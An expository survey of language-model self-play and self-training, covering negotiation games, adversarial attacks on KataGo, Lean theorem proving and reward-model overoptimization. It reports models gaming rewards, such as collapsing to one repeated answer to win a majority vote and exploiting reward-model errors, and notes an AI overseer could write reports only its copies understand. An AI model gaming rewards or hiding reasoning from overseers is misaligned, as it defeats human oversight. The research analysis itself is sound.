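Language models start out with many human conventions, including language, which may make self-play safer for them. A study of the negotiation game Deal or No Deal offers some support for this. In the game, two players divide a few books, hats and balls, which are worth different points to each player. They discuss the split and then privately submit what they want to receive. If the proposals don't fit together, both players score zero.

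In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had GPT-3.5 play 500 games with itself, then trained it on the dialogues with above-average scores. They did this for up to ten rounds. In the cooperative version, where both players receive the combined points, the model's average score with people rose from 4.6 to 11.6. When each player kept only their own points, it rose from 0.8 to 4.9.

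These are large gains from self-play without examples of human negotiation, and they are evidence that self-play can teach cooperation with people. But nearly all of the improvement came from completing more deals. In the cooperative version, the share of games with people that ended in agreement rose from 33% to 64%. The model had learned to follow the rules and stopped inventing items, but it showed little sign of negotiating better. Even after training, only 38% of cooperative games with people ended in a split where neither player could have scored more without the other scoring less.

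In the strictly competitive version, where each player's reward was their own points minus the other's, the model and its copy did develop a private convention. Few games produced a positive score, so the model had little to learn from. It began submitting what the other player should receive instead of what it wanted for itself. Its copy did the same, so their proposals matched. When the model played people in preliminary tests, about 95% of games ended without a deal.

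Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for the cooperative model to overfit to itself, or that training on text by many people has a similar effect to practising with many partners. The model's scores with people peaked and began to fall before the tenth round, which fits the first explanation somewhat better.

### Superhuman programs that lose to weak opponents

The second failure occurs in Go, which requires no cooperation. KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program, and it learns much as AlphaZero does. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary solely to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

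The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million simulations per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by steering the game towards a kind of position where KataGo misjudges whether a large group of its own stones is safe. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the group. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from game records and used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

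The minimax guarantee does not apply here because KataGo's training had not reached an equilibrium. The final score can correct a program's errors only in positions that come up during training. If both copies misjudge the same kind of position, neither gains much by steering the game there. DORA had a similar weakness in two-player Diplomacy. It beat top human players, but a program that Bakhtin and colleagues trained specifically to exploit it won at least 86% of the time.

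### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its self-play games from positions typical of the attack. The original adversary soon stopped winning. After Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against the defended program.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences and trained new adversaries against each. The first was the developers' own, which by then had more than twice as much training on the attack. The second alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The third was a new Go program with a different type of neural network, in case the original design was to blame. When the defended programs ran 65,536 simulations per move, adversaries still won 56%, 42% and 78% of games, respectively. Most of the successful attacks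 were variations on the original one, and people could easily have defended against them.

The defences did make attacks require more computation. After the nine rounds, one new adversary won 81% of games when the defender ran 512 simulations per move, but another version of that adversary won only 4% at 4,096. Defending against any one fixed attack also took little computation. But each defence worked mostly against the attacks it had trained on, and finding new attacks took far more computation than learning to stop them.

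Since changing the network did not help, Tseng and colleagues think self-play itself is a likely cause, because a program that plays only opponents of equal strength may never explore the positions that expose its errors. They suggest training against a much wider range of attacks, or using methods like DeepNash's that aim more directly at an equilibrium, but they did not test either on Go.

### What an overseer would need

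An AI overseer, a model that checks other models' work on people's behalf, has to be useful to people and reliable against models unlike itself. Suppose a developer trains one to find flaws planted by its copies, with a perfect check on every answer. It could still learn to write reports that only its copies can interpret, and could miss kinds of flaw that they never plant, without lowering its training score.

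Developers can test for the first problem by checking whether people given the reports can find and fix the flaws. For the second, they can freeze the overseer and train a separate model to get past it. The KataGo results suggest repeating that test with a newly trained attacker after every fix. A model in training against a fixed overseer also has the Go adversaries' advantage of many attempts at a target that doesn't adapt. Attack-and-defence training of language models reduces this advantage by updating both sides, but in Go, nine rounds of similar training still left the defender open to new attacks.

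## How far does self-play take language models when a machine checks the answer?

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check a language model's answer about as reliably as the rules of Go determine who won a game. With these checks, models trained by self-play have solved problems that models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning did not. On one fixed set of theorems, a small model trained by self-play outperformed another almost a hundred times its size, but those theorems came from school, competition and undergraduate mathematics. AI has also proved theorems that no human mathematician had been able to prove, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, but accounts of that proof credit an expert's guidance and the model's own mathematics, not self-play.

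### How a proof checker replaces the rules of a game

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Suppose a model has to prove that the sum of two even numbers, 2m and 2n, is even. It has to name a whole number k for which 2m + 2n = 2k. Lean accepts the proof if the model names m + n and shows the algebra, but rejects it if the model names m × n. Longer proofs consist of many such steps, and Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks each one.

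Lean can check proofs without being good at finding them, so it stays reliable even if a model becomes better at mathematics than any person. It is fast enough for training but much slower than scoring a game; Bailey and colleagues allowed up to 200 seconds per proof. Running code provides a similar check on a model's prediction of what a program will output.

But a fixed list of theorems doesn't adapt to the model the way an opponent in a game does, and the model learns nothing from a theorem it fails on every attempt. Asymmetric self-play tries to fix this by having one copy of a model invent theorems that another copy can only just prove.

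### Self-play with a Guide

Bailey and colleagues wanted to see how many theorems from a fixed set a model could prove if self-play ran for a long time. They began with problems that software had translated into Lean. A translation error can make a problem false, so they had another model try to disprove each one and discarded those it disproved. After they removed easy problems and other suspected errors, 3,323 remained.

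Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, gives a language model three roles. A Solver writes proofs, a Conjecturer invents theorems, and a Guide grades the invented theorems. All three started from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that its developers had already trained heavily on Lean. Each round of training has four steps:

1. For every target that the Solver has not yet proved, the Conjecturer writes a simpler theorem that should help with it.
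2. The Solver makes eight attempts at each target and each invented theorem, and Lean checks them.
3. The Guide grades the invented theorems for relevance and clarity.
4. The Solver trains on its accepted proofs, leaving out problems it already solves more than half the time. The Conjecturer trains on a reward for its theorems.

The Conjecturer's reward is R_solve × R_guide. If s is the share of the Solver's attempts at a theorem that succeed, then

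R_solve = 1 − s

except that R_solve is 0 if s is zero or among the highest 30% in the round. The theorems that earn most are those the Solver can barely prove. The Guide's grade is

R_guide = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Relevance runs from 0 to 5 and complexity from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem includes assumptions it doesn't need, and 0 otherwise. A complexity of 3 or 4 sets the whole grade to 0.

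If the Solver proves an invented theorem in two of its eight attempts, R_solve is 0.75. If the Guide rates the theorem's relevance 4 and its complexity 1, and finds no unnecessary assumptions, R_guide is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and the reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. A theorem of the same difficulty whose conclusion was a messy combination of unrelated alternatives would receive no reward.

Bailey and colleagues counted a target as solved once any attempt during training succeeded. They fitted a curve to the running total of solved targets to estimate where it would level off. The estimated ceiling for Self-Guided Self-Play was 7% higher than for the best of three ordinary reinforcement learning methods. These ceilings are extrapolations, but the Self-Guided Self-Play run did pass the projected ceiling for ordinary reinforcement learning in fewer than 80 rounds.

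After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more targets than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model did at pass@4, which counts a target as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeds. Long self-play evidently made up for a large difference in size on these problems. But by then the small model had made about 1,600 attempts at each target and had trained on its successes, so the comparison doesn't show that it was better at mathematics.

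### Why a perfect checker was not enough

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Bailey and colleagues ran versions without some of them.

| Version | What the invented theorems were like | Targets solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | Related to the targets and about as simple | Projected ceiling of 67.1% |
| No Guide | Increasingly long and convoluted | Projected ceiling of 65.5% |
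| No Guide, and no training for the Conjecturer | Soon too easy for the Solver | More than ordinary reinforcement learning, but fewer than with a trained Conjecturer |
| No Guide, and no targets shown to the Conjecturer | Difficult but no help with the targets | No more than ordinary reinforcement learning |

Without the Guide, more than 80% of the invented theorems eventually had conclusions that joined several claims with "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the targets. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. For one target about the sides of a triangle, the full method produced a related theorem that assumed an order for the side lengths, which is a useful step in a proof by cases, while the version without the Guide produced a convoluted list of alternatives.

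This version gave the Solver far more provable theorems to train on, yet it solved fewer targets, because a convoluted statement can be difficult to prove without teaching the Solver anything that helps with other problems. So even a perfect answer checker doesn't ensure that the training problems are good.

The Guide's contribution was modest, though. The two projected ceilings differ by 1.6 percentage points, not much more than the estimates' typical variation of 1.1 points. Without the Guide, self-play still clearly beat ordinary reinforcement learning. The gain disappeared only when the Conjecturer also stopped seeing the targets, so most of the benefit seems to have come from tying the invented theorems to problems people had chosen.

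Bailey and colleagues also shaped the Guide by hand. After a long test run, they read the invented theorems, looked for flaws and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalise them. They kept the Guide fixed during training, but expect that it would need to learn too on harder problems, because what makes a useful stepping stone changes as the Solver improves. Training the Guide would mean relying more on a model's own verdicts, which has its own risks.

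The Solver's training method also mattered. With a widely used type of reinforcement learning, the Solver's proofs quickly lost their variety, and it came to solve each theorem either every time or never. The Conjecturer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning, and self-play did no better than the same reinforcement learning method alone.

Mathematics makes the Conjecturer's job of inventing problems unusually easy, because Lean can check a proof of any well-formed statement. Bailey and colleagues point out that a Conjecturer for programming would have to write the tests as well as the problem, and one for robotics would need a simulator and a reward. Many alignment tasks are more like robotics. For example, a model that invents a scenario for testing an AI auditor also has to provide a way to tell whether the auditor got it right.

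### Self-play with other sources of truth

The Self-play Theorem Prover (STP), by Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma, is the closest predecessor of Self-Guided Self-Play and also uses Lean. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) describes STP as training the conjecturer to propose theorems that the current prover can barely prove. The conjecturer builds new theorems from ones the prover has already solved, without a particular target. The conjectures tend to cluster around a few topics even when the starting statements are diverse, according to *LeanConjecturer* (2025). In Bailey and colleagues' comparison, Self-Guided Self-Play overtook STP after about a million generated outputs.

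*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* suggests one way to understand why the choice of theorems matters. It links two theorems if every prover in a given class would succeed on them at similar rates. Under this framework, practice on an invented theorem should help most when links connect it to the target. This fits the finding that difficult but unrelated theorems were useless.

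*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that also learned from Lean's proof checks. According to Nature Asia (2025), AlphaProof trained on 80 million statements that software had translated into Lean. AlphaProof and a geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind (2024) reported this as the first silver-medal performance by an AI system.

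AlphaProof is only partly an example of self-play. It could train further on a hard problem by practising on related ones, but according to Bailey and colleagues, a fixed version of Google's Gemini model wrote those problems. In their own experiment, a Conjecturer that did not learn soon ran out of theorems hard enough to be useful. AlphaProof's much larger supply of problems may have made this less of a limitation.

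*Absolute Zero* (2025) replaces the proof checker with a Python interpreter. The model sets itself programming problems, and running the code determines the correct answers. The training used no outside problems, while one comparable system, PRIME-Zero, trained on 457,000 mathematics problems and 27,000 programming problems. The model still began with a great deal of human knowledge, because it was a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 already trained on large amounts of text. Bailey and colleagues list Absolute Zero among the methods that reward invented problems only by how often the solver succeeds. They found that such rewards caused trouble mainly in runs longer than earlier researchers had tried.

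Answers to questions about the world are harder to check than code. *Search Self-play* (2025) deals with this by starting from the answer. The proposer receives an answer from a prepared list, searches for evidence about it and writes a question that leads to it. For example, if the answer were a certain bridge, the proposer might ask which bridge a particular engineer completed in a particular year. The same model also plays the solver, which has to find the answer by searching and competes with the proposer in a zero-sum game.

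To stop the proposer from winning with unanswerable questions, the system gives the solver all the documents the proposer found and takes away its search tools. The question passes only if the solver can then answer it correctly. This check ensures that the documents support the answer, but it can't correct errors in them, and a question may have a second valid answer that they don't mention.

*SearchMaster* (2026) identifies further weaknesses. The prepared list limits what the proposer can ask about. A later method dropped the list and rewarded questions according to the solver's success rate, but that rate doesn't distinguish questions that require a real search from those that need only a quick lookup. As with Lean, checking the answers did not solve the problem of question quality, so *SearchMaster* explicitly builds evidence, difficulty and the use of search tools into the training.

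### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where a particular function equals zero. Those points help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean and had no readable paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, estimates that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

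A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several independent proof checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. To guard against malicious code, the communities ran the checks on an exported copy that could not execute anything.

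Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check of all 175,187 files. The proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

This is strong evidence that a proof checker can be trusted on proofs far beyond what people can check by reading. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician released a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Readers soon reported problems, and mathematicians were still working through the draft days later. By then, the much longer Lean proof had passed.

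*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is much weaker evidence about self-play. It quotes Alpöge's account, in which he combined two ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work towards a similar situation for the full problem. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The timeline runs from October 6 to November 16. Human guidance evidently mattered, especially early on, and so did Claude's ability to carry the argument through. The account doesn't attribute either to self-play, and it describes Lean as a way of formalising the argument, not as a source of training rewards.

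Other AI results needed less guidance. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a report that Alpöge worked with Claude for months, whereas most of the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. Anthropic also reports that an earlier request to Claude about the Riemann hypothesis didn't lead to a proof but produced a partial result as a by-product. So expert guidance isn't always necessary, but these accounts don't show that self-play replaced it.

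AI is also making proof checkers useful for more of mathematics. Udinmwen (2026), in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, reports that Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, which people had expected to take years. This removes some of the human work that limited the supply of checkable problems. Someone still has to check that each formal statement matches what people meant, and the same would be true of a proof that an AI system is safe.

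People disagree about how much we can infer from this about other fields. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". Williams thinks they may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. Even Yudkowsky's prediction covers only tasks with a definite test, which many of the most important alignment tasks lack.

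### Does training add ability or sharpen it?

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives language models new abilities or only makes them better at producing answers they could already produce occasionally. If it only makes those answers more frequent, even a perfect verifier can't take a model much beyond where it started.

The case for sharpening begins with the way RLVR works. Training can reinforce a correct answer only after the model has produced one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

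pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises the chance per attempt to 50%, the model will seem far more capable, even though 1,000 samples from the original model would probably have included a correct answer.

Some of Bailey and colleagues' results fit this view. Of the three reinforcement learning methods they tried, the one that made the Solver's proofs less varied also solved the fewest targets. With another method, the number of newly solved targets per round fell towards zero. Even the best of the three left 1,346 targets unsolved after 4 million generated outputs.

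Self-play did better on those targets and solved almost 10% of them. The main obstacle is that a model can't learn from a target it never solves, and invented theorems offer a way around this. Suppose the Solver has a one-in-a-billion chance of proving a target but can prove a simpler, related theorem once in eight attempts. It can learn from the simpler theorem first, which may raise its chance on the target enough for ordinary training to take over. The last 300 targets it solved in the experiment followed this pattern, with more of the theorems invented for each target becoming suitable for training as the Solver got closer to proving it. But a Solver that was simply improving overall might show the same pattern.

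The figure of almost 10% probably overstates the advantage. The 1,346 targets were those a single run had failed to solve, and a second run of the same method might have solved a few of them by luck. Self-play also had 8 million outputs, twice as many. But its progress on these targets was steady from the start, and on the full set it also outperformed repeated sampling without training. Luck and extra attempts are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain.

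Whether self-play adds abilities also depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. A useful test is whether the model can solve a problem in a practical number of attempts, and by that test self-play did add some ability in Bailey and colleagues' experiment. If attempts were unlimited, no training could add an ability, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability and would eventually write every proof that fits within its maximum output length. How far gains from self-play can go is still unclear, since the experiment used one small model that had already had a great deal of training on Lean.

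The Riemann proof makes it harder to believe that language models can only repeat what they have seen. Williams quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March 2026 that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. But the proof doesn't settle the dispute about RLVR. Torres cites a number theorist who says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, much of which Claude could have learned from text before any reinforcement learning. The accounts of the proof don't separate what Claude gained from that text, later training and weeks of work with an expert.

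## What happens when a model judges its own training?

Most tasks have no equivalent of Lean or a Python interpreter, so developers need a substitute for the correct answer, and the easiest one to get is the model's own judgment. Training on that judgment often works at first, and on some mathematics problems it has matched training on the true answers. But the gains usually stop within a few rounds, and in several experiments accuracy then fell sharply. Gains lasted longer with methods that still used some information from outside the model.

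### Majority vote among a model's own answers

A majority vote is the least independent substitute, because it uses nothing except the answers the model already gives. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a model attempt each mathematics problem 32 times and treated its most common final answer as correct:

r(y) = 1 if attempt y ends in the most common answer, and 0 otherwise

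Suppose 14 attempts give 72, 10 give 68, and the other 8 each give a different answer. The 14 attempts earn the reward, whether or not 72 is right.

If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and its mistakes are scattered, a vote across many attempts will almost always pick the right answer. But if the model makes the same mistake half the time, more attempts make the vote more likely to pick that mistake. A mistake that recurs on the same kind of problem is called a systematic error, and training on the vote makes it more frequent.

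Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of competition problems and tested it on others. At best, training by voting roughly doubled the model's accuracy. On two of the three training sets, it did about as well as training on the true answers. On the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, it reached 75% of the final performance of training on the true answers.

The DAPO run then collapsed, with accuracy peaking after about 400 to 600 updates and then falling, while training on true answers kept improving. As accuracy fell, the reward suddenly jumped because the model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer for every problem. Giving the same answer every time earned the full reward, as in the collapse that Pu and colleagues produced.

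Three remedies helped. The first was to test the model during training on a small set of problems with known answers and stop when its accuracy peaked. Using 1% of the DAPO problems was enough for this. The second was to collect the votes once, from the original model, and keep them fixed. This was stable and worked about as well, though fixed votes can't become more accurate as the model improves. The third was to train only on the third of the problems where the model's answers agreed most, which prevented the collapse over three passes through the data. That result is encouraging, but the method avoids the hardest problems, which a model would have to learn from to exceed human ability.

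Developers can't rely on the vote for a warning, either. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar method three times, and each run ended with the model repeating itself endlessly. In one run, the vote's accuracy on the training problems rose from 78% to 85% as the share of test answers cut off at the length limit rose from 47% to 96%.

### R-Zero: voting on problems the model wrote

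R-Zero (2025) also uses no human-written problems. A proposer writes mathematics problems, and a solver attempts each one several times and trains on its own majority answer. According to *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the proposer's reward favours problems of medium difficulty. It uses the same formula as *Explorer-Zero*, 1 − |2p − 1|, minus a penalty for near-duplicate problems. In R-Zero, however, p is the share of attempts that agree with the most common answer, not the share that are correct, so an ambiguous problem that splits the solver's attempts evenly between two answers earns the full reward.

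Wang and colleagues ran R-Zero for 15 rounds, starting from a 4-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on 500 held-out problems peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts also fell, from 75.4% to 55.6%, so the model had lost the ability to solve some problems, not just become less consistent.

R-Zero peaked even earlier in a comparison by Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) in *J-Zero*. Its average score on tests with checkable answers rose from 44.9 to 49.6 over two rounds, then declined.

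### Self-scoring, and why SPIN stops at its examples

A model can also grade its own answers and train to prefer the ones it graded highest. This works on tasks where answers are too varied to settle by vote, such as writing an essay. But as Chu and colleagues point out, it risks reinforcing the model's biases. A model that overrates confident answers will learn to write more of them, and nothing in the training corrects the grades.

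SPIN (Self-Play Fine-Tuning) replaces the grades with a comparison to fixed examples. In the version that Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, describe, the model's previous version answers a set of prompts for which good responses already exist. The new version then trains to tell the two apart by minimising the average of

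ℓ( λ log[p(y)/p_old(y)] − λ log[p(y′)/p_old(y′)] ), with ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z))

Here y is the example response, y′ is the previous version's response, and p and p_old are the probabilities that the new and previous versions assign to a response. The loss falls when the new version makes the example response more likely and the previous version's response less likely. The new version then becomes the opponent for the next round.

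Once the model's responses have the same distribution as the examples, y and y′ are interchangeable, so the quantity inside ℓ averages zero for any new version of the model. Because ℓ is convex, its average is then at least ℓ(0) = log 2, or about 0.69. Leaving the model unchanged already gives that value, so further training can't lower the average.

Chen and colleagues also derive how the model comes to match its examples. Under ideal conditions, each round multiplies a response's probability by (p_data/p_old)^(1/λ), where p_data is its probability among the examples and p_old is its probability under the model before that round, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, and people choose the first 80% of the time while the model chooses it 20%. With λ = 2, the model's share rises to 50%, then 67%, then 74%. It keeps approaching 80% but never passes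 it, even if the first response is always better.

Human performance is therefore the ceiling if people wrote the examples, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. In their experiment, OpenAI's models generated the example dialogues, so those models' performance was the ceiling. The average benchmark score rose from 58.1 to 63.2 over four rounds, with gains of about 2.7 points in the first round, 1.3 in the second and 1.0 in the last two combined.

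### Fixed reward models and judges that keep learning

A reward model is a separate network, usually trained on people's preferences, that scores responses. A fixed reward model can't drift along with the model it scores, but that model can still learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They let a large "gold" reward model stand in for human raters and trained smaller reward models on its verdicts. As they optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. When they simply picked the highest-scoring of many responses, the gold score followed

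gold score = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, a measure of how far the responses have moved, and α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gold score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and is back at zero when d is 10. For reinforcement learning, the curve has a logarithm in place of the second d. Larger reward models gave better results for the same amount of optimisation.

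Researchers later explored whether the judge could improve too. Language Self-Play (2025) extended self-play without outside training data to open-ended tasks, but Chu and colleagues argue that its fixed judge may limit how much the model can improve. Their system, J-Zero, trains a proposer, a solver and a judge in turn.

Training the judge on its own verdicts would be circular, so J-Zero trains it on pairs of answers whose ranking should follow from how the system produced them. In one kind of pair, the solver's answer counts as better than the proposer's, because only the solver was trained to answer well. In the other, an answer the system assembled from solutions to subtasks counts as better than one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

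These assumptions were only partly right. Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers in each pair. It preferred the solver's answer 88% of the time at first and about 66% later, as the problems became harder. It preferred the assembled answer only 21% of the time in the first round, more than half the time from the fourth round, and 70 to 80% later. Many of the judge's early lessons were therefore probably wrong.

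The judge still helped the model improve. With a frozen judge, the model improved for about three rounds and then reached a plateau. With a judge that kept learning, it improved through all ten rounds, from 44.9 to 54.4 on tests with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended ones. Language models grade the open-ended tests, so part of that gain could come from a style that model judges score highly, but this is less likely to explain the gain on checkable answers.

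This is the best evidence that training without a ground-truth outcome signal can last, but I'd treat it with caution for two reasons. J-Zero's judge started as a ready-made reward model, so its judgments came partly from outside the system. The experiment was also short, with ten rounds of 15 solver updates, or 150 in total. Shafayat and colleagues saw accuracy on DAPO peak only after 400 to 600 updates, though the two set-ups are too different to compare update for update.

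### Practising for a problem that nobody can check

*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) applies self-play to one hard programming problem at a time, without any way to check answers to that problem. A proposer writes simpler, related problems, and a solver trains on them before attempting the original. In one example, the original problem was to find the largest common divisor of a group of K numbers that includes a given number, and a practice problem was to find the largest integer that divides at least K numbers in a list.

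The proposer creates each practice problem by first writing a program and then writing a problem statement to match it. Running that program on hidden tests produces the correct outputs, and the solver earns a reward only if its own program gives the same outputs.

When no verifier was available for the target, self-play raised the share of correct submissions on difficult problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench by 35 percentage points. Most of the gain came in the first ten training steps, and accuracy then stayed roughly level. Majority voting did slightly better than self-play when the right solution was already the model's most common one. When the right solution ranked third or lower, majority voting failed, while self-play still produced some correct submissions.

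The method still relies on code execution to verify every practice problem. It also produced almost no improvement on targets that the original model solved in at most 10% of attempts. Yoshiyama and colleagues conclude that the method makes a model more reliable on problems it can already sometimes solve. To use the method in alignment, a developer would need practice tasks that a machine can check and that resemble the real task closely enough for the skill to carry over.

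### How much of the improvement is noise?

Part of the disagreement about self-training may come from measurement. Xu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B twice on the same competition problems, without training it in between, and gave it 128 attempts at each problem in each test. The model failed every attempt at 25 problems in the first test, but solved 7 of them at least once in the second. By a common measure of new abilities, those 7 problems would have counted as learned, 28% of the ones it had failed before.

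The next experiment compared training methods on the same stream of problems. Training on answers that matched the majority vote changed accuracy by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 percentage points in three runs that differed only in their random seed. Training on a stronger model's answers raised accuracy by 13 to 16 points in every run. Of 22 problems that the original model almost never solved, training on the stronger model's answers detectably improved performance on 8 to 11 per run, while the self-training methods did so on at most 2.

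These results cover three rounds with one model, so they don't show that longer self-training would fail too. Noise can't explain the doubled accuracy that Shafayat and colleagues found, or R-Zero's 14-point fall, but a reported gain of two or three points from a single run is weak evidence.

### Bad problems or too little to learn?

Two other explanations from 2026 take the declines as real and disagree about the cause. Pu and colleagues blame the problems that enter training. In their output-prediction task, they varied both rewards and the filter that runs each program twice before admitting it, starting from a model with about 14% accuracy:

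| Filter | Solver's reward | Proposer's reward uses | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On | True output | True output | 71% |
| On | Agreement with its other attempts | True output | 67% |
| On | Agreement with its other attempts | Proposer's own claimed output | 67% |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.2% |
| Off | True output | Proposer's own claimed output | 0.6% |
| Off | Agreement with its other attempts | True output | 0.2% |
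| Off | Agreement with its other attempts | Proposer's own claimed output | 0.7% |

Rewarding agreement worked nearly as well as rewarding true answers when the filter was on. Without the filter, even rewarding true answers didn't help, because the training set filled up with programs whose output changed from one run to the next. Accuracy was still 65% when the filter let through 20% of the programs it should have rejected, but fell to 0.4% when it let through 40%.

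This is strong evidence that bad problems can ruin training whatever the reward. But the filter works by running code, so it is a ground-truth check on the problems instead of the answers. Even good problems don't always prevent collapse. Training with voting still collapsed on the DAPO problems, which had definite answers and came mainly from a site for training competition mathematicians. Difficulty may explain the difference, since Shafayat and colleagues saw earlier collapse on harder problems.

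Learning also stalled despite the filter. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's problems qualified, and loosening the filter made things worse.

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for this kind of plateau. It defines learnable information as the patterns in the training data that a model of a given size and computing budget can absorb. Very easy problems contain few such patterns, and problems that are far too hard look like noise to the model. On this view, self-play stalls when it generates more data without adding learnable information. The paper proposes passing the solver's improvements on to the proposer and verifier, increasing the model's capacity as training continues, and bringing in outside information.

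J-Zero's results fit the first of these proposals, because progress lasted longer when the judge improved with the solver. Bailey and colleagues' theorem-proving system fits too, because its proposer kept producing provable theorems that did little to improve the solver.

Wang and colleagues tested a related idea by measuring how new each round's data was. They fitted a small language model to one round's problems and answers, then checked how much worse it predicted the next round's. In their R-Zero run, this measure fell to zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. In all six self-training runs they tracked, it gave a warning one to four rounds before the peak. Stopping soon after the warning raised average accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, less than a percentage point below the result of stopping at the best round.

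The measure is a useful warning sign, but it tracks novelty rather than learnable information, so a proposer that began writing gibberish would score well. The timing also doesn't prove that a lack of new information caused the decline.

The filter experiments therefore suggest that bad problems cause some collapses, while a lack of new information that the model can learn seems to explain plateaus better.

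Neither account requires the model to judge itself, and training can collapse even with an outside check. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained a model on a fixed set of competitive programming tasks, with an automatic grader running its code. In one run, accuracy rose from 25% to 81% in 50 updates but was near zero by update 200. Accuracy also rose and then fell in shorter runs with several random seeds and two model sizes.

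But in Lin's runs, the grader's scores fell along with the model's ability, so the developer could see the failure. Returning to the best checkpoint after each stage raised average final accuracy from 12% to 22%. With majority voting, the reward rose as the model failed, so a developer with no correct answers to check against would have had no reason to return to an earlier checkpoint.

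## How accurate must a verifier be?

How accurate a verifier must be for self-play depends on how hard the task is and whether the model can learn to repeat wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Correct answers are rare on hard problems, so even a verifier that seldom accepts a wrong answer can end up accepting more wrong answers than correct ones. Harder tasks therefore require a verifier that makes fewer of these mistakes.

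### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), proposes that the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. Wei calls this "verifier's law" and lists five properties that help:

- People agree on what counts as a good solution.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many checks can run at the same time.
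- The verdict closely follows the solution's real quality.
- The check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

As evidence, Wei points out that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past decade had the first four properties, and that AI has solved most of them. But Wei observes that a benchmark without those properties would be unlikely to become popular. These results are therefore weak evidence of how AI does on tasks that are hard to check.

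Developers can sometimes make a task easier to check by doing work in advance. An answer key makes it trivial to mark a competition problem, and a thorough set of tests saves someone from reading a program line by line.

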